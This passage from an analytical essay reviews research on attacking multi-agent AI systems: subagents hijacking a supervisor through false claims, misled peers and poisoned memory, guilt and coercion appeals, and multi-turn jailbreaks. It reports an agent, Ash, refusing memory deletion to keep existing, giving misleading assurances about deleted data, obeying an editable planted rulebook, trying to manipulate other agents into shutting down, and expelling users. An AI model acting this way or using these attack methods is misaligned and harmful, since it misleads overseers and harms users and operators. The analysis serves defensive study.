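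Misled peers raised the attacker's success with Gemini 3.6 Flash almost as much as forged history did. DeepSeek V4 Flash almost never accepted the claim on its own, but accepted it about a third of the time when misled peers confirmed it. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the bare claim so often that misled peers added little.

GLM-5.3 is the exception, since the bare claim worked better on it than the claim with any kind of support. Zhang and colleagues offer no explanation. Perhaps supporting material only adds reasons to reject a claim that the supervisor would have accepted without it.

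The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of confirmation, because each strategy used a different subagent: a delivery agent made the bare claim, a payment agent forged the history, and a daily-planning agent misled its peers. A request to hear about every task sounds more natural from a planner than from a courier. So some of Gemini's rise from 16 to 97 per cent may be due to who was asking and how, rather than to the peers' support. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker's identity and wording could affect the results. Running every strategy from the same subagent would show how much of the rise was due to these differences.

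### Recommendations and refusals

Misled peers outperformed colluding ones with all six models in the table, by 70 per cent to 9 with Kimi K3 and 97 to 19 with Gemini. Zhang and colleagues conclude that supervisors are easier to persuade than to pressure. The result is a little surprising, since the colluding peers could withhold their services, while the misled but honest ones could only make a suggestion. But a refusal gives the supervisor a problem to notice, whereas a suggestion to keep the planner informed takes almost no effort to follow and comes from an agent with no motive to lie.

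The pattern doesn't always hold. When a Kimi K3 attacker faced a GPT-5.6 Sol supervisor, collusion succeeded in 85 per cent of tasks and misled peers in 78.

Honest subagents that pass on the attacker's request are in the same position as the purchasing officer the fraudster telephoned. Under the formula for *c*, their recommendations should count as one, because the attacker prompted them all. Two agents can also reassure each other when neither has evidence of its own.

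Misled peers usually helped the attacker become an adviser to the supervisor, though, rather than take control. Of Gemini's 97 per cent, the attacker took over assigning work in only 38 percentage points, and the supervisor consulted it first in the other 59. Kimi K3 often consulted the attacker but handed over control in 7 per cent of tasks. An adviser can still do harm, since it learns about business that doesn't concern it and can steer the supervisor's choice.

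The user might well notice nothing. Gemini's team completed 98 per cent of its tasks correctly while misled peers were promoting the attacker. The attacker needn't be a strong model. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, an attacker run by Qwen3.8 Flash reached 73 per cent through misled peers and 58 per cent with the claim alone.

### Retries, repetition and memory

Zhang and colleagues repeated the bare claim in 12 separate runs, each starting from the same clean memory, and measured how often at least one attempt worked. The chance rose from below 20 per cent to around 65 per cent for Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, and from about 50 per cent to nearly 90 per cent for Kimi K3. Most of the gain came within the first few attempts.

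If every attempt on every task had an independent 16 per cent chance of success, at least one of 12 attempts at a task would succeed 88 per cent of the time. The lower figure for Gemini suggests that it resisted consistently on some tasks and gave in easily on others.

With some models, repetition was more effective within one continuous history, where the supervisor remembered earlier claims and ordinary tasks separated the attempts. Gemini reached 100 per cent after three attempts, and Kimi K3 rose from about 20 per cent after one to nearly 90 per cent after nine.

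The researchers also followed Qwen3.8 Flash through 100 tasks, during which the attacker made nine attempts, the last at task 63. The success rate over the latest 15 ordinary tasks stayed near zero at first, then settled at 20 to 30 per cent as the attempts accumulated. It rose further after the attacker stopped, peaking at about 67 per cent near task 80.

The delay came from the harness's memory. Every five tasks, the harness extracted facts from its recent summaries and wrote some of them, including some of the attacker's claims, into notes that the model saw on every later task. A subagent's assertion then looked like the team's own record, with no sign of who had made it. The rate fell again as ordinary work filled the memory, but not to zero. This is one run of one model, so the size and timing of the peak could easily differ in another. Still, it shows that deleting a malicious subagent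 may leave its claims in memory.

### Defences that Zhang and colleagues tried

The supervisor's default instructions had no rule on whether a subagent could change its own role or redirect future work, which partly explains the high success rates. Zhang and colleagues added one, telling the supervisor to treat other agents' claims of permission as unverified unless the user's current instruction or trusted information from the system confirmed them.

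The warning cut the success of the bare claim from 83 to 26 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that of the web-page strategy from 79 to 16 per cent for Gemini. It did little against a forged ongoing task, probably because the forgery describes work under way and doesn't look like a claim of permission. The warning made the web page more effective against GPT-5.6 Sol, possibly because the supervisor treated the web subagent's report as the confirmation it had been told to look for, although the subagent had only relayed what the attacker's page contained.

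A second defence let subagents communicate only with the supervisor, so that none could assign work to another. When the attacker forged an ongoing task, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 85 to 52 per cent. When the attacker misled peers, it no longer took over any tasks, but it still influenced the supervisor's decisions more than 85 per cent of the time with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini. The defence restricted who could assign work, which software can enforce, but did not stop the supervisor from taking bad advice.

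More reasoning did not reliably protect the models, although it did help on the factual questions that Soffer and colleagues used. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini remained vulnerable to a forged ongoing task at every level of reasoning effort, and Qwen3.8 Flash became more vulnerable as it reasoned longer. Reasoning can expose a wrong answer to a logic puzzle because the puzzle contains the information needed to check it, but a well-made forgery contains nothing that contradicts it. A model may use the extra effort to work out how to go along with the attacker.

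Successful attacks added an average of 4.4 tool calls to a task, compared with 0.6 for unsuccessful ones, so a harness could flag tasks that take unusually many steps. Zhang and colleagues didn't test how many attacks this would catch or how often it would flag tasks by mistake.

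## Appeals from a harmed party, and threats

The supplier's employee in the accounts fraud only complained about a missing payment and late wages, and never asked the agent to change an account number. A real employee in that position would deserve a helpful answer. The agent must be able to give one without basing decisions about other people's money or records on a complaint.

### What a harmed person can ask for

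When someone says an agent has harmed them, the agent should read the complaint and check whatever facts it can. In the accounts case, that means looking up whether the last payment went out. The agent can usually also pause the action the person is complaining about. If the complaint is right, the person can ask for a correction, such as the removal of a false statement or a new payment to the account on file.

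An apology is harder for an agent to give. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) draws on the philosopher Nick Smith's account of the most serious kind of apology, in which the speaker acknowledges the facts, accepts responsibility and has the standing to accept blame. An accounts agent can acknowledge that a payment is late and say sorry for the trouble, but it may not have the authority to accept liability for the firm. The harmed person can therefore ask to be referred to someone who has that authority.

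A model's apology is also weak evidence that it was at fault or will put things right. According to *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of users' hostility towards chatbots, 56.6 per cent of the assistants' genuine apologies only deflected the complaint. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better if both cooperate. They told models how the last round had gone, let them apologise and then asked for their next move. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they had exploited the other player, and rarely when they had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 also apologised when it had been exploited. In the version with no earlier history, all 30 such trials ended with both players refusing to cooperate.

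A harmed person has a claim against whoever caused the harm, but the claim covers only that harm and doesn't give them a general right to command. A driver who scrapes a neighbour's car owes the neighbour a repair, but the neighbour can't tell the driver where to work. A more serious harm justifies a larger remedy, but still only for that harm. A harm can therefore add at most a narrow triple to those that describe standing, such as (tenant, demand correction, the tenant's own record). Similarly, European data-protection law sometimes lets people require an organisation to erase data about them, but this gives them no say over its other records or who manages them.

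### The agent that published six names

Ash, one of the agents in the two-week trial by Shapira and colleagues, posted on Discord and Moltbook about its first week of sending emails. The post named six researchers in the lab without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained in the public Discord channel that this felt like a violation of privacy. Ash agreed, apologised for not asking first, and offered to remove Alex's name or the whole list.

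That offer fitted the complaint. Alex rejected it and asked to see the full document, which Ash supplied. Alex then told Ash that it would keep violating people's privacy unless it deleted everything. Ash removed the researchers' names, email addresses and research descriptions from its long-term memory file and daily logs.

Alex next wanted to inspect the memory file. Ash wouldn't show all of it but offered a record of what it had just removed. That record would presumably have included the other researchers' details, so this compromise risked another breach of privacy. When Alex demanded that Ash delete the entire file, Ash offered to do so, then changed its mind and called the demand disproportionate. Alex accused it of lying again. Finally, Alex told Ash to leave the server, presenting this as a personal boundary. Ash agreed and also refused to deal with users who had no part in the dispute.

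A second researcher, Adam, then pointed out that Ash had said its record of Alex was gone, but had acknowledged knowing Alex in a separate private conversation. Ash explained that it had removed the names from its files, but that the current session still contained the earlier conversation. This was accurate, but it sounded like an excuse because Ash's earlier assurance had been misleading. Adam's discovery made Alex's accusation of dishonesty more convincing, but it gave neither of them authority over Ash. The episode would be a role handoff if the two had planned it together, but a real dispute with a second critic if Adam had simply noticed the discrepancy.

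Ash couldn't carry out its promise to withdraw either. It announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but it had no way to mute the channel, so it replied whenever someone new addressed it.

Ash did refuse one demand. Alex offered to forgive Ash if it deleted its whole memory file, but Ash declined because it would "cease existing as a coherent agent". Another agent argued that losing one's memory is not the same as dying, and Ash still refused. In a private channel, however, Ash deleted its memory files for an impostor using its owner's name. These are only two episodes, but they suggest that a false claim of ownership could get Ash to delete its memory even though an appeal to guilt failed.

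After Ash had spent more than an hour promising to leave, its owner, Chris, wrote that this was Ash's server and that Ash should kick out anyone who wanted it gone. Ash answered that it would stay. One message was enough because Chris, unlike Alex, had the right to decide where Ash worked. Ash could have asked Chris as soon as Alex's demands went beyond the post. But Chris's message didn't settle whether Ash had wronged Alex, and following it literally would have meant kicking out someone with a valid complaint.

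### Making amends and obeying

Shapira and colleagues conclude that Ash confused making amends with obeying. Whenever Alex rejected a remedy, Ash took the rejection as a reason to offer a bigger one, without considering that the demands might be hostile. This explains the escalation from the post to the server well. It doesn't explain why Ash refused to show or delete the whole memory file, since an agent that simply obeyed would have done both. Ash kept its concessions proportionate when they concerned its own memory, but not when they concerned its place on the server, where Chris and other people used it.

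They suggest that training models to be helpful and responsive to distress made Ash exploitable. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) offer indirect support in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They trained five models to give warmer replies, and the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The models did especially badly when users expressed vulnerability. A summary for their university (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) adds that the warmer models were 40 per cent more likely to endorse users' false beliefs. But these results concern what a model says is true, not what it will give up to make amends.

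This case is harder than an ordinary scam because Alex's original complaint was true. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines an appeal to guilt as making people feel that they have done wrong or harmed others, whether by acting or by failing to act. A true accusation can fit that definition, so an agent that recognises an appeal to guilt still has to work out whether it owes anything. If Ash had dismissed Alex as a manipulator, it would have left a real breach of privacy uncorrected. Ash needed to accept the complaint and still check whether each demand followed from it.

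Shapira and colleagues contrast the case with an attack that failed. A researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had stolen Andy's accounts. Both agents recognised a familiar trick and refused to cooperate. The contrast suggests that Ash gave way because it really had done wrong, whereas Doug and Mira had only a suspicious story to reject. That is plausible, but Doug and Mira also ran on a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, and one episode on each side is too little to tell which difference explains the outcome. Their firmness also had a drawback, because they rejected every form of proof the sender offered, so a real owner who had lost the accounts would have had no way to regain their trust.

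### A test of proportion

Ash had no threshold at which it would stop offering more. Three questions could supply one. Does the remedy repair the stated harm? Who bears its cost? Would the principal approve it? In Ash's case, they separate the first offer from most of what followed:

| Remedy | Does it repair the stated harm? | Who bears the cost? | Would Chris approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Alex's name out of the post | Yes, as far as anyone still can | Hardly anyone | Almost certainly |
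| Delete all the researchers' details from memory | Partly, since the harm came from publishing them | Chris, whose agent loses its notes | Probably for Alex's details, but Ash should ask about the rest |
| Show Alex the whole memory file | No | Anyone else the file mentions | Probably not |
| Delete the whole memory file | No | Chris and the people Ash works with | Probably not |
| Leave the server | No, the post would still be online | Chris and the other users | No, as his message showed |

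Alex's rejection of an offer doesn't change these answers. But it may mean Ash has misunderstood the harm, so Ash should ask what harm the offer doesn't repair. If Alex mentions a copy of the post on another site, Ash can extend the remedy to that copy. If Alex replies only that nothing could be enough, Ash should refer the matter to Chris instead of looking for a larger sacrifice.

The question of who would bear the cost matters because those people are often absent from the conversation. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) makes this point about customer service, where a small number of users can obtain unauthorised concessions and shift the cost to others. An agent that hears only from the customer who wants a refund may see granting it as a simple kindness.

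Whether the principal would approve is an imperfect test, because a principal may want to do too little. An owner who hoped to keep a privacy breach quiet might reject even the removal of a name. The agent still shouldn't repeat the breach or lie about it, and it can tell the harmed person where else to complain. An agent under pressure may also wrongly conclude that the principal would approve. When a remedy would require the principal to give up something significant, the agent should ask the principal first.

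The test also exposes the accounts fraud. A new account number would fix the late payment only if the old one were wrong, and the employee's distress is not evidence that it was.

### Distress, guilt and urgency in experiments

Emotional wording by itself often has little effect. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed a sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear or another emotion before questions on subjects such as mathematics and medicine. The accuracy of three open models usually changed very little, and stronger wording made only a modest difference. Effects varied more on questions about social situations.

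A user's feelings more clearly affect whether a model criticises that user. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models 200 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models first judged each post as someone else's story and then replied to it as the user's own. When the story was the user's own, Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 27.7 per cent of its critical judgments and Llama 3.3 withheld 46.3 per cent. Telling the models that the user had been feeling lonely raised the rate by an average of 12.9 percentage points, and distress raised it by 10.3. Joy also raised it, by 7.8, so much of the effect seems to come from mentioning any feelings.

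In *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), simulated patients pressed 19 models, acting as doctors, for scans, antibiotics or opioids that medical guidelines advised against. Each patient used one of five tactics: expressing fear, citing studies, describing friends' experiences, insisting repeatedly, or treating the matter as already decided. Each tactic succeeded in between 35.1 and 39.3 per cent of conversations, and the differences were not statistically significant. Success rates varied far more between models, from 0 to 100 per cent. No patient made a plain request without one of these tactics, so the experiment can't show how often that would have worked.

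Agents that control money can resist an obvious attack but still grant a sympathetic stranger's request. In *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), airline customers included an explicit command to issue a $500 credit in an ordinary question, and no agent issued it in 144 attempts. But when a brother asked for a family exception on his sister's booking, agents gave the refund 34 times out of 36. They might have refunded anyone who asked about the booking, so this result doesn't show whether the family appeal made a difference.

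A harsher tone doesn't always help the person making the demand. In *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated customer kept asking a shop's agent for something its written policy forbade. A commanding, urgent tone raised Mistral Large 3's failure rate by 6.5 percentage points compared with a polite one, but the effect depended on the model. Models also failed with polite customers, Claude Opus 4.8 in 28 per cent of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 per cent. In many tasks, the customer finally asked for a remedy that the policy did permit, and an agent that had resisted the forbidden request still failed if it refused this one. This scoring is sensible because a harmed person may demand too much and still deserve help.

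Urgency can even make an agent more cautious. In Tan, Li and Zhao's *AgentPhishing* (2026), email agents complied less often with fraudulent emails that used urgent wording, while emails that continued an existing task were more dangerous. These are correlations, so other features of the emails could explain them. In one email, a friendly supposed colleague asked for a secret access token to finish setting up some software, and Kimi K2.5, the model behind Ash, complied.

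Comparisons between emotional messages are also easy to confound. In *Under Pressure* (2026), small models revised code after a follow-up message. The calm message asked for the most truthful answer, but the urgent one asked for something that worked on the visible tests. Any difference in the code could therefore come from the different request or from the urgency. A test of guilt should keep the demand the same and vary only whether the agent really caused the harm.

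### When an appeal becomes a threat

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo et al., 2026) distinguishes three ways one agent can steer another. Persuasion gives the other agent information, arguments or framings to use in its reasoning. Deception introduces false information. Coercion threatens or inflicts harm so that the other agent complies to avoid it. A scaffolder who truthfully describes late wages is persuading the agent, a fraudster who invents them is deceiving it, and either would be coercing it by threatening to damage the firm unless the agent pays.

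Smith and colleagues compared the three in negotiations between two agents arranging a meeting for their users. They told one agent to use a particular method to get the time it preferred. Without such an instruction, it got that time in 2.7 per cent of negotiations.

| Method | Got the preferred time | Ended with no meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deception | 69.7% | 13.4% |
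| Coercion | 53.5% | 44.7% |

An agent scored 1 for its preferred time, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a costly one or no meeting. With coercion, 98.2 per cent of negotiations ended in either the preferred time or no meeting, and the average score was about 0.54. An agent that always settled for an acceptable time would have scored 0.5 without making threats. Agents using deception averaged at least 0.70. Persuasion and coercion often failed because the other agent, usually Claude Sonnet 4.6, offered a compromise and the first agent turned it down. The coercion negotiations had a limit of eight turns instead of twelve, so some that failed might have succeeded with more turns.

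All three methods also made agents that review other agents' work more likely to approve it, and deception was the most effective. But reviewers that rejected a request after a threat usually mentioned the threat explicitly and disregarded it. An agent that resists open threats may therefore still believe an invented story about unpaid wages.

An agent can learn from a threat what may happen if it refuses, but the threat gives the speaker no new authority. Some threats are legitimate. A customer may be entitled to write a bad review or complain to a regulator, and the agent shouldn't treat the customer as an attacker for threatening to do so. It should tell its principal about the threat, because the principal would bear the consequences and can decide whether to make an exception. If someone threatens to hurt a person, the agent should alert people who can protect that person, whether or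 not it believes the complaint behind the threat.

An AI system can enforce a rule and still respond to the person's feelings. In an example from *EIBench* (2026), a simulated customer demanded a full refund 35 days after a purchase, past the 14-day limit, and threatened to leave bad reviews. One model kept repeating the policy, and the customer ended the conversation angrier. A model trained to handle emotions acknowledged how the customer felt, asked what was really wrong and offered a solution within the policy, which the customer accepted.

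## Escalation across turns and sessions

The fraudster in the accounts case can spread the attempt over several messages. The agent answers each one, and its answers stay in the conversation, where later messages can build on them.

### How a reply becomes part of the next request

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write a model's reply at turn *t* as

*r*ₜ = *M*(*q*ₜ | *H*ₜ₋₁),

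where *M* is the model, *q*ₜ is the latest message and *H*ₜ₋₁ is everything before it. The new message and reply then join the history, so the model reads its own earlier words along with everyone else's.

Suppose the purchasing colleague asks the agent only to save the new account number as a draft. The agent agrees because saving a draft sends no money. A message under the finance director's name then asks it to finish the update. Under the firm's rule, this is the same change that the agent had no valid approval to make an hour earlier. But a model trained to be helpful and to continue text coherently may well compare the request with the draft instead of the rule, and treat it as a small step that completes work in progress.

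In this version of the fraud, one apparent party obtains the concession and another exploits it. The agent has little reason to object when the colleague asks for a draft, because the request requires no special authority. But having the draft doesn't give the director's message any more authority.

In 2024, Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan described Crescendo, an early gradual escalation attack. It starts with a harmless conversation and gradually steers it towards an answer that the model would refuse to give if asked outright. Crescendo and most of its successors are jailbreaks, so researchers test them on dangerous requests. These tests provide evidence about how conversation history affects a model's judgment, but they don't measure whether a model would let the wrong person change a bank record.

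### Four ways to spread out an attack

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *SoK* and sort 45 multi-turn jailbreaks by how the attacker organises a harmful aim across the interaction. One attack can belong to several classes.

| Class | What the attacker does | What a monitor needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | Uses earlier messages to make a later request look reasonable | Usually the whole conversation |
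| Strategy refinement | Plans a route to the goal and often revises it after refusals | Usually the whole conversation |
| Trajectory branching | Explores related conversations and uses what each one reveals | All the branches together |
| Session splitting | Divides the goal among separate sessions and combines the answers elsewhere | All the sessions, linked |

A monitor that read the accounts messages one at a time would find four ordinary office messages. If the colleague asked for the draft in a private chat and the director's message arrived in the staff channel, even a monitor that read each conversation in full could miss the connection between them.

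A jailbreak monitor may have to infer a dangerous aim from steps that are each harmless on their own, but a rule about who may change bank details applies to the last step regardless of what came before it.

### The effect of more attempts

Reported success rates often rise with the number of turns. A longer conversation adds context that can influence the model, lets the attacker learn from the model's replies, and allows more attempts. Each explanation suggests a different defence. Clearing old messages might reduce the influence of earlier context, less informative refusals might give the attacker less to learn from, and a limit on retries might help against repeated attempts.

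Repetition alone can make an attack much more likely to succeed, as it could for the impostors who kept trying to pass as an agent's owner. If each independent attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰), even though the model is no weaker on the tenth attempt than on the first.

Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. If one request in twenty always works and the others never do, the average success rate is also 5 per cent, but trying each request ten times succeeds no more often than trying it once. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the general point that near-identical retries, fresh variations and attempts that adapt to refusals produce different curves. It advises against combining single-attempt, multi-attempt and multi-turn results into one measure of a model's robustness.

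Researchers also have to decide what counts as an attempt. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) defines success at *N* attempts as the share of harmful requests for which at least one of *N* trials succeeds. A trial can be an entire conversation or a single turn within it.

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 35 per cent for single-turn attacks and 86 per cent for attacks over five turns. The paper attributes the gain to feedback and gradual steering. But if five independent attempts each had a 35 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.65⁵), so retries alone could in principle explain the whole gain.

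### Comparisons that control for attempts

Li and colleagues compared three ways of making the same harmful requests: asking directly, repeating the request with minor rewording, and Foot-in-the-Door, which starts with safe, related topics and escalates. The repetitive conversations were about as long as the escalating ones. GPT-4o complied with 12 per cent of direct requests, 18 per cent of repeated ones and 71 per cent of escalating ones. Across all four models tested, repetition added only 2 to 6 percentage points to the direct rate, while escalation succeeded 44 to 96 per cent of the time.

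Even two independent attempts, each with a 12 per cent chance of success, would have succeeded at least once 23 per cent of the time, so repetition within one conversation achieved less than this predicts. Some requests may never work, and a refusal that stays in the conversation history may make the next refusal more likely.

Another of their tests fixed the number of turns and varied the preparatory questions. With Llama 3, questions of rising severity succeeded in 82 per cent of cases, compared with 46 per cent for repeated mild questions. But on two older Vicuna models, the two approaches did equally well, at 96 and 100 per cent. The order of the questions can matter, but escalation isn't always necessary.

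In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang and colleagues ran five published attacks on 159 harmful requests, first with up to 50 interactions each and then with no more than ten. They also checked how far the results depended on the judge, the AI model that decides whether an attack succeeded. These are the success rates against GPT-5:

| Attack | Up to 50 interactions, attack's own judge | Up to 10 interactions, attack's own judge | Up to 10 interactions, three judges agree |
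|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |

The smaller budget cut X-Teaming's success rate by almost half and barely changed Crescendo's. Requiring all three judges to agree had an even larger effect on Foot-in-the-Door, cutting its success rate from 86.8 to 17.6 per cent with GPT-4o and the larger budget. The 71 per cent that Li and colleagues report for the same attack may therefore depend heavily on their judge. A lenient judge could raise the success rates of escalating attacks in particular, because they may produce partial answers that it counts as successes.

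Feedback seems to help attacks even when the number of turns and retries is fixed. Li and colleagues built three versions of X-Teaming with the same limits on both. Against GPT-4o, the version with a fixed plan succeeded in 54 per cent of cases, the one that adapted its strategy in 64 per cent, and the one with a full set of planning agents in 82 per cent. The stronger versions also had more planning resources, so feedback may not explain the whole difference. In *MT-JailBench*, Crescendo and X-Teaming did best under the strictest conditions, and they were the only two attacks that wrote each message in response to the conversation so far.

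### Context without a live attacker

When a finished conversation is replayed, the attacker can't react to the model. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) tested 14 models by replaying 4,371 attacks from a public contest, using either the attacker's last message alone or the full sequence of messages. Contestants had competed for a $6,500 prize pool by trying to make an AI payment agent send money to recipients its policy didn't allow.

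The full sequence greatly helped one family of attacks but didn't help most others. At one policy level, full sequences led to 113 forbidden payments, and 111 of these came from one group of 103 attempts built around a forged receipt. That looks more like the effect of planted evidence, such as the forged minutes at The Wall Street Journal, than of a long conversation gradually weakening the model's resistance. The replay may understate the effect of context, because the recorded messages responded to a different model's replies. Uchibeke's company makes the payment-control system that the study evaluates, but this comparison doesn't depend on that system.

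An attacker with a good message may not need a long exchange. In *M2S* (2025), researchers rewrote multi-turn jailbreaks as single messages, which often succeeded at least as frequently as the originals. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) describes an agent trained to attack another agent. Its peak success rate on the hardest training tasks was 73.1 per cent with one message and 77.4 per cent with up to three. But both attacks had already benefited from feedback, since the rewritten messages came from existing jailbreaks and the attacking agent had learned from many earlier trials.

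*MultiBreak* (2026) suggests the opposite. When each got one attempt, multi-turn conversations succeeded more often than single prompts with the same harmful aims, and the success rate rose with the number of turns. However, different programs wrote the single prompts and the conversations, and the researchers grouped the conversations by how many turns they had needed to succeed. Either choice could have widened the gap.

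Not every turn in a successful attack is necessary. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) removed one earlier exchange at a time and regenerated the model's last reply, and the attack still succeeded in 52.9 per cent of cases. Some of the failures after a removal may have been chance, since a model can answer the same message differently each time. Researchers could similarly study a role handoff by deleting the colleague's or the supplier's message and running the final request several times with and without it.

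### Agents led through harmless-looking steps

Most of these experiments measure what a model writes, but *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that also use tools. Its system, STING, divides a harmful job into steps and asks an agent to carry them out one at a time, posing as a user with an ordinary-sounding purpose. The 44 scenarios came from AgentHarm, an existing test of whether agents help with harmful tasks. The score, out of 100, reflects how much of the job the agent completed, including whether it used the right tools in the right order.

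| Model | Single prompt | STING, up to 5 plans | STING, up to 10 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 |

STING had more attempts than the single prompt. It ran several plans of up to ten turns each and kept the best score, while the single prompt was tried once. Going from five plans to ten added 3 to 5 points for every model, so extra attempts account for some of STING's gain. They may not account for all of it, especially with Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek-V3.2, but a fair test would give the single prompt the same number of retries. For Gemini 3 Flash, the difference between the two is within the margin of error.

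More turns don't automatically help. X-Teaming, a method designed for chatbots, scored lower than the single prompt on all five agents, even though it could try up to five strategies.

Checking each user message separately was a weak defence. A filter for malicious prompts reduced Qwen3-Next's harmful score by only 3.8 per cent in English. A general safety instruction reduced it by 38.9 per cent but also lowered performance on harmless tasks by 5.7 per cent. The filter's poor result makes sense because STING writes steps that look harmless individually. An accounts agent faces a similar problem when one message asks for a draft, another confirms a number and a third asks it to complete the task.

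### Several programs behind one speaker

STING uses four AI programs: one makes the plan, one writes the messages, one detects refusals and one checks whether each step is complete. But the agent under attack sees a single user. X-Teaming also divides planning, writing and checking among several programs that appear to the target as one speaker.

Researchers often call such systems multi-agent jailbreaks, but the agents are usually on the attacker's side, and the target model sees only one party making requests. The results are evidence about planning and persistence. They can't show whether a model trusts a request more when a second apparent party supports it.

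Session-splitting attacks are closer in form to role handoffs, because separate sessions can look like separate users. But each session supplies only part of an answer, and the attacker combines the parts elsewhere. No speaker vouches for another to the same model. *The Show-Up Attack* is more relevant because its supervisor receives input from several subagents, some of which recommend the attacker.

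Researchers could measure what the extra speakers add by sending an agent the same sequence of messages under one name and then under three. The three-name version wouldn't necessarily work better, since plain repetition worked better than separately named speakers in Hu and Qu's experiment.

The attacking programs are still relevant to role handoffs because a program that plans steps and tracks refusals could also play several invented people consistently, as Mythos 5 did with two.

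### Thirteen ways to repeat the same demand

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when one user keeps pushing. It tested eight recent models on 200 questions, with reasoning switched off. In each conversation, the user asked a question and then pushed a particular answer or opinion three times, more directly each time.

The researchers ran every question under 13 conditions. One was plain repetition, eight added a fallacious argument, such as an appeal to authority or popularity, and four added emotions such as joy, despair or anxiety. The words that pushed the answer were identical in all 13, so only the framing could explain any difference between them.

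Plain repetition led models to endorse the user's answer at the end of 15.0 per cent of conversations, compared with 12.9 per cent for fallacious arguments and 13.2 per cent for emotional ones. Both kinds of argument were also slightly less effective than repetition in a comparison of the same models on the same questions.

Repeating the push also added little, since a model that resisted once usually kept resisting. Of the concessions that remained at the end, 84.0 per cent first appeared after the first push, 9.3 per cent after the second and 6.6 per cent after the third. A concession remained at the end of 13.2 per cent of conversations, or 16.5 per cent if temporary concessions count. The first push produced lasting concessions in about 11 per cent of conversations. Three independent attempts at that rate would have succeeded about 30 per cent of the time.

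The kind of question mattered much more than the framing. Models abandoned a well-established fact in 1.3 per cent of conversations and the answer to a hard logic puzzle in 29.7 per cent. When the user pushed a personal choice, such as a decision about their own wellbeing, models endorsed it 77.0 per cent of the time. Models conceded in 35.5 per cent of conversations about hard puzzles they couldn't solve, but in only 3.5 per cent of conversations about those they could. When the researchers retested two models with maximum reasoning, the models solved almost all the puzzles and never adopted the user's wrong answer.

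More reasoning would help the accounts agent less, because it can't deduce a scaffolding firm's bank account number. If it can't look the number up or ask the firm, it is in much the same position as a model given a puzzle it can't solve.

A finance director's name could still do harm, even though authority had a weak effect in this experiment. The user cited authority to support an answer, but nobody claimed the right to approve an action. The models had no tools and no business instructions reserving a decision for one person. Every push also came from the same user, so the experiment didn't test what would happen if the second came from a colleague and the third from someone who said they hadn't been paid.

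### What an agent carries into the next session

A new session begins with whatever the harness saved from earlier ones. OpenClaw, the harness in the trial by Shapira and colleagues, prompts the agent to save important information in its memory files before compressing a long conversation. An agent keeps its doubt about a speaker only if the doubt is recorded in one of these files or the agent can still see the old conversation.

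What carries over between channels and sessions can favour the attacker. Ash was suspicious of the false Chris in one channel but not in a new private one, while in *The Show-Up Attack*, false claims in the supervisor's memory still had an effect after the attacker had stopped. A new session also hides earlier refusals, which makes another try more like an independent attempt. If ten tries are independent and a planted claim raises the chance of success from 5 to 10 per cent per try, the chance that at least one works rises from about 40 to 65 per cent.

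Suspicion can also spread between agents. Shapira and colleagues describe one agent warning another that its cooperation with a researcher looked like a response to social engineering. The two then worked out a shared safety policy. A warning passed on or written down can protect other agents that never saw the original conversation.

In another case from the trial, a planted document had the opposite effect. A researcher called Negev, who was not Ash's owner, proposed that they write a "constitution" for running the Discord server. Ash agreed and saved a link to it in its memory file. The document was on an outside website, where Negev could still edit it.

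Negev later added rules, including holidays on which agents had to behave in special ways. Ash followed them after being reminded to check the constitution. On one holiday, supposedly a security test day, it tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and emailed one of them, Flux, for that purpose. Another holiday allowed it to send emails without asking permission. Negev also added a list of banned members, with offences that sounded invented, such as violence and privacy violations, and asked Ash to enforce it. Ash removed people from the server, including some of the researchers.

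Ash accepted the text at an address and later obeyed different text at the same address. A saved link has this weakness whenever someone else can edit the page, as with the altered company wiki in OpenAI's example. Ash's memory file recorded where to find the rules, but that didn't give Negev the authority to change them. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash couldn't detect that someone untrustworthy was updating its rules, or reason about why it was following them.

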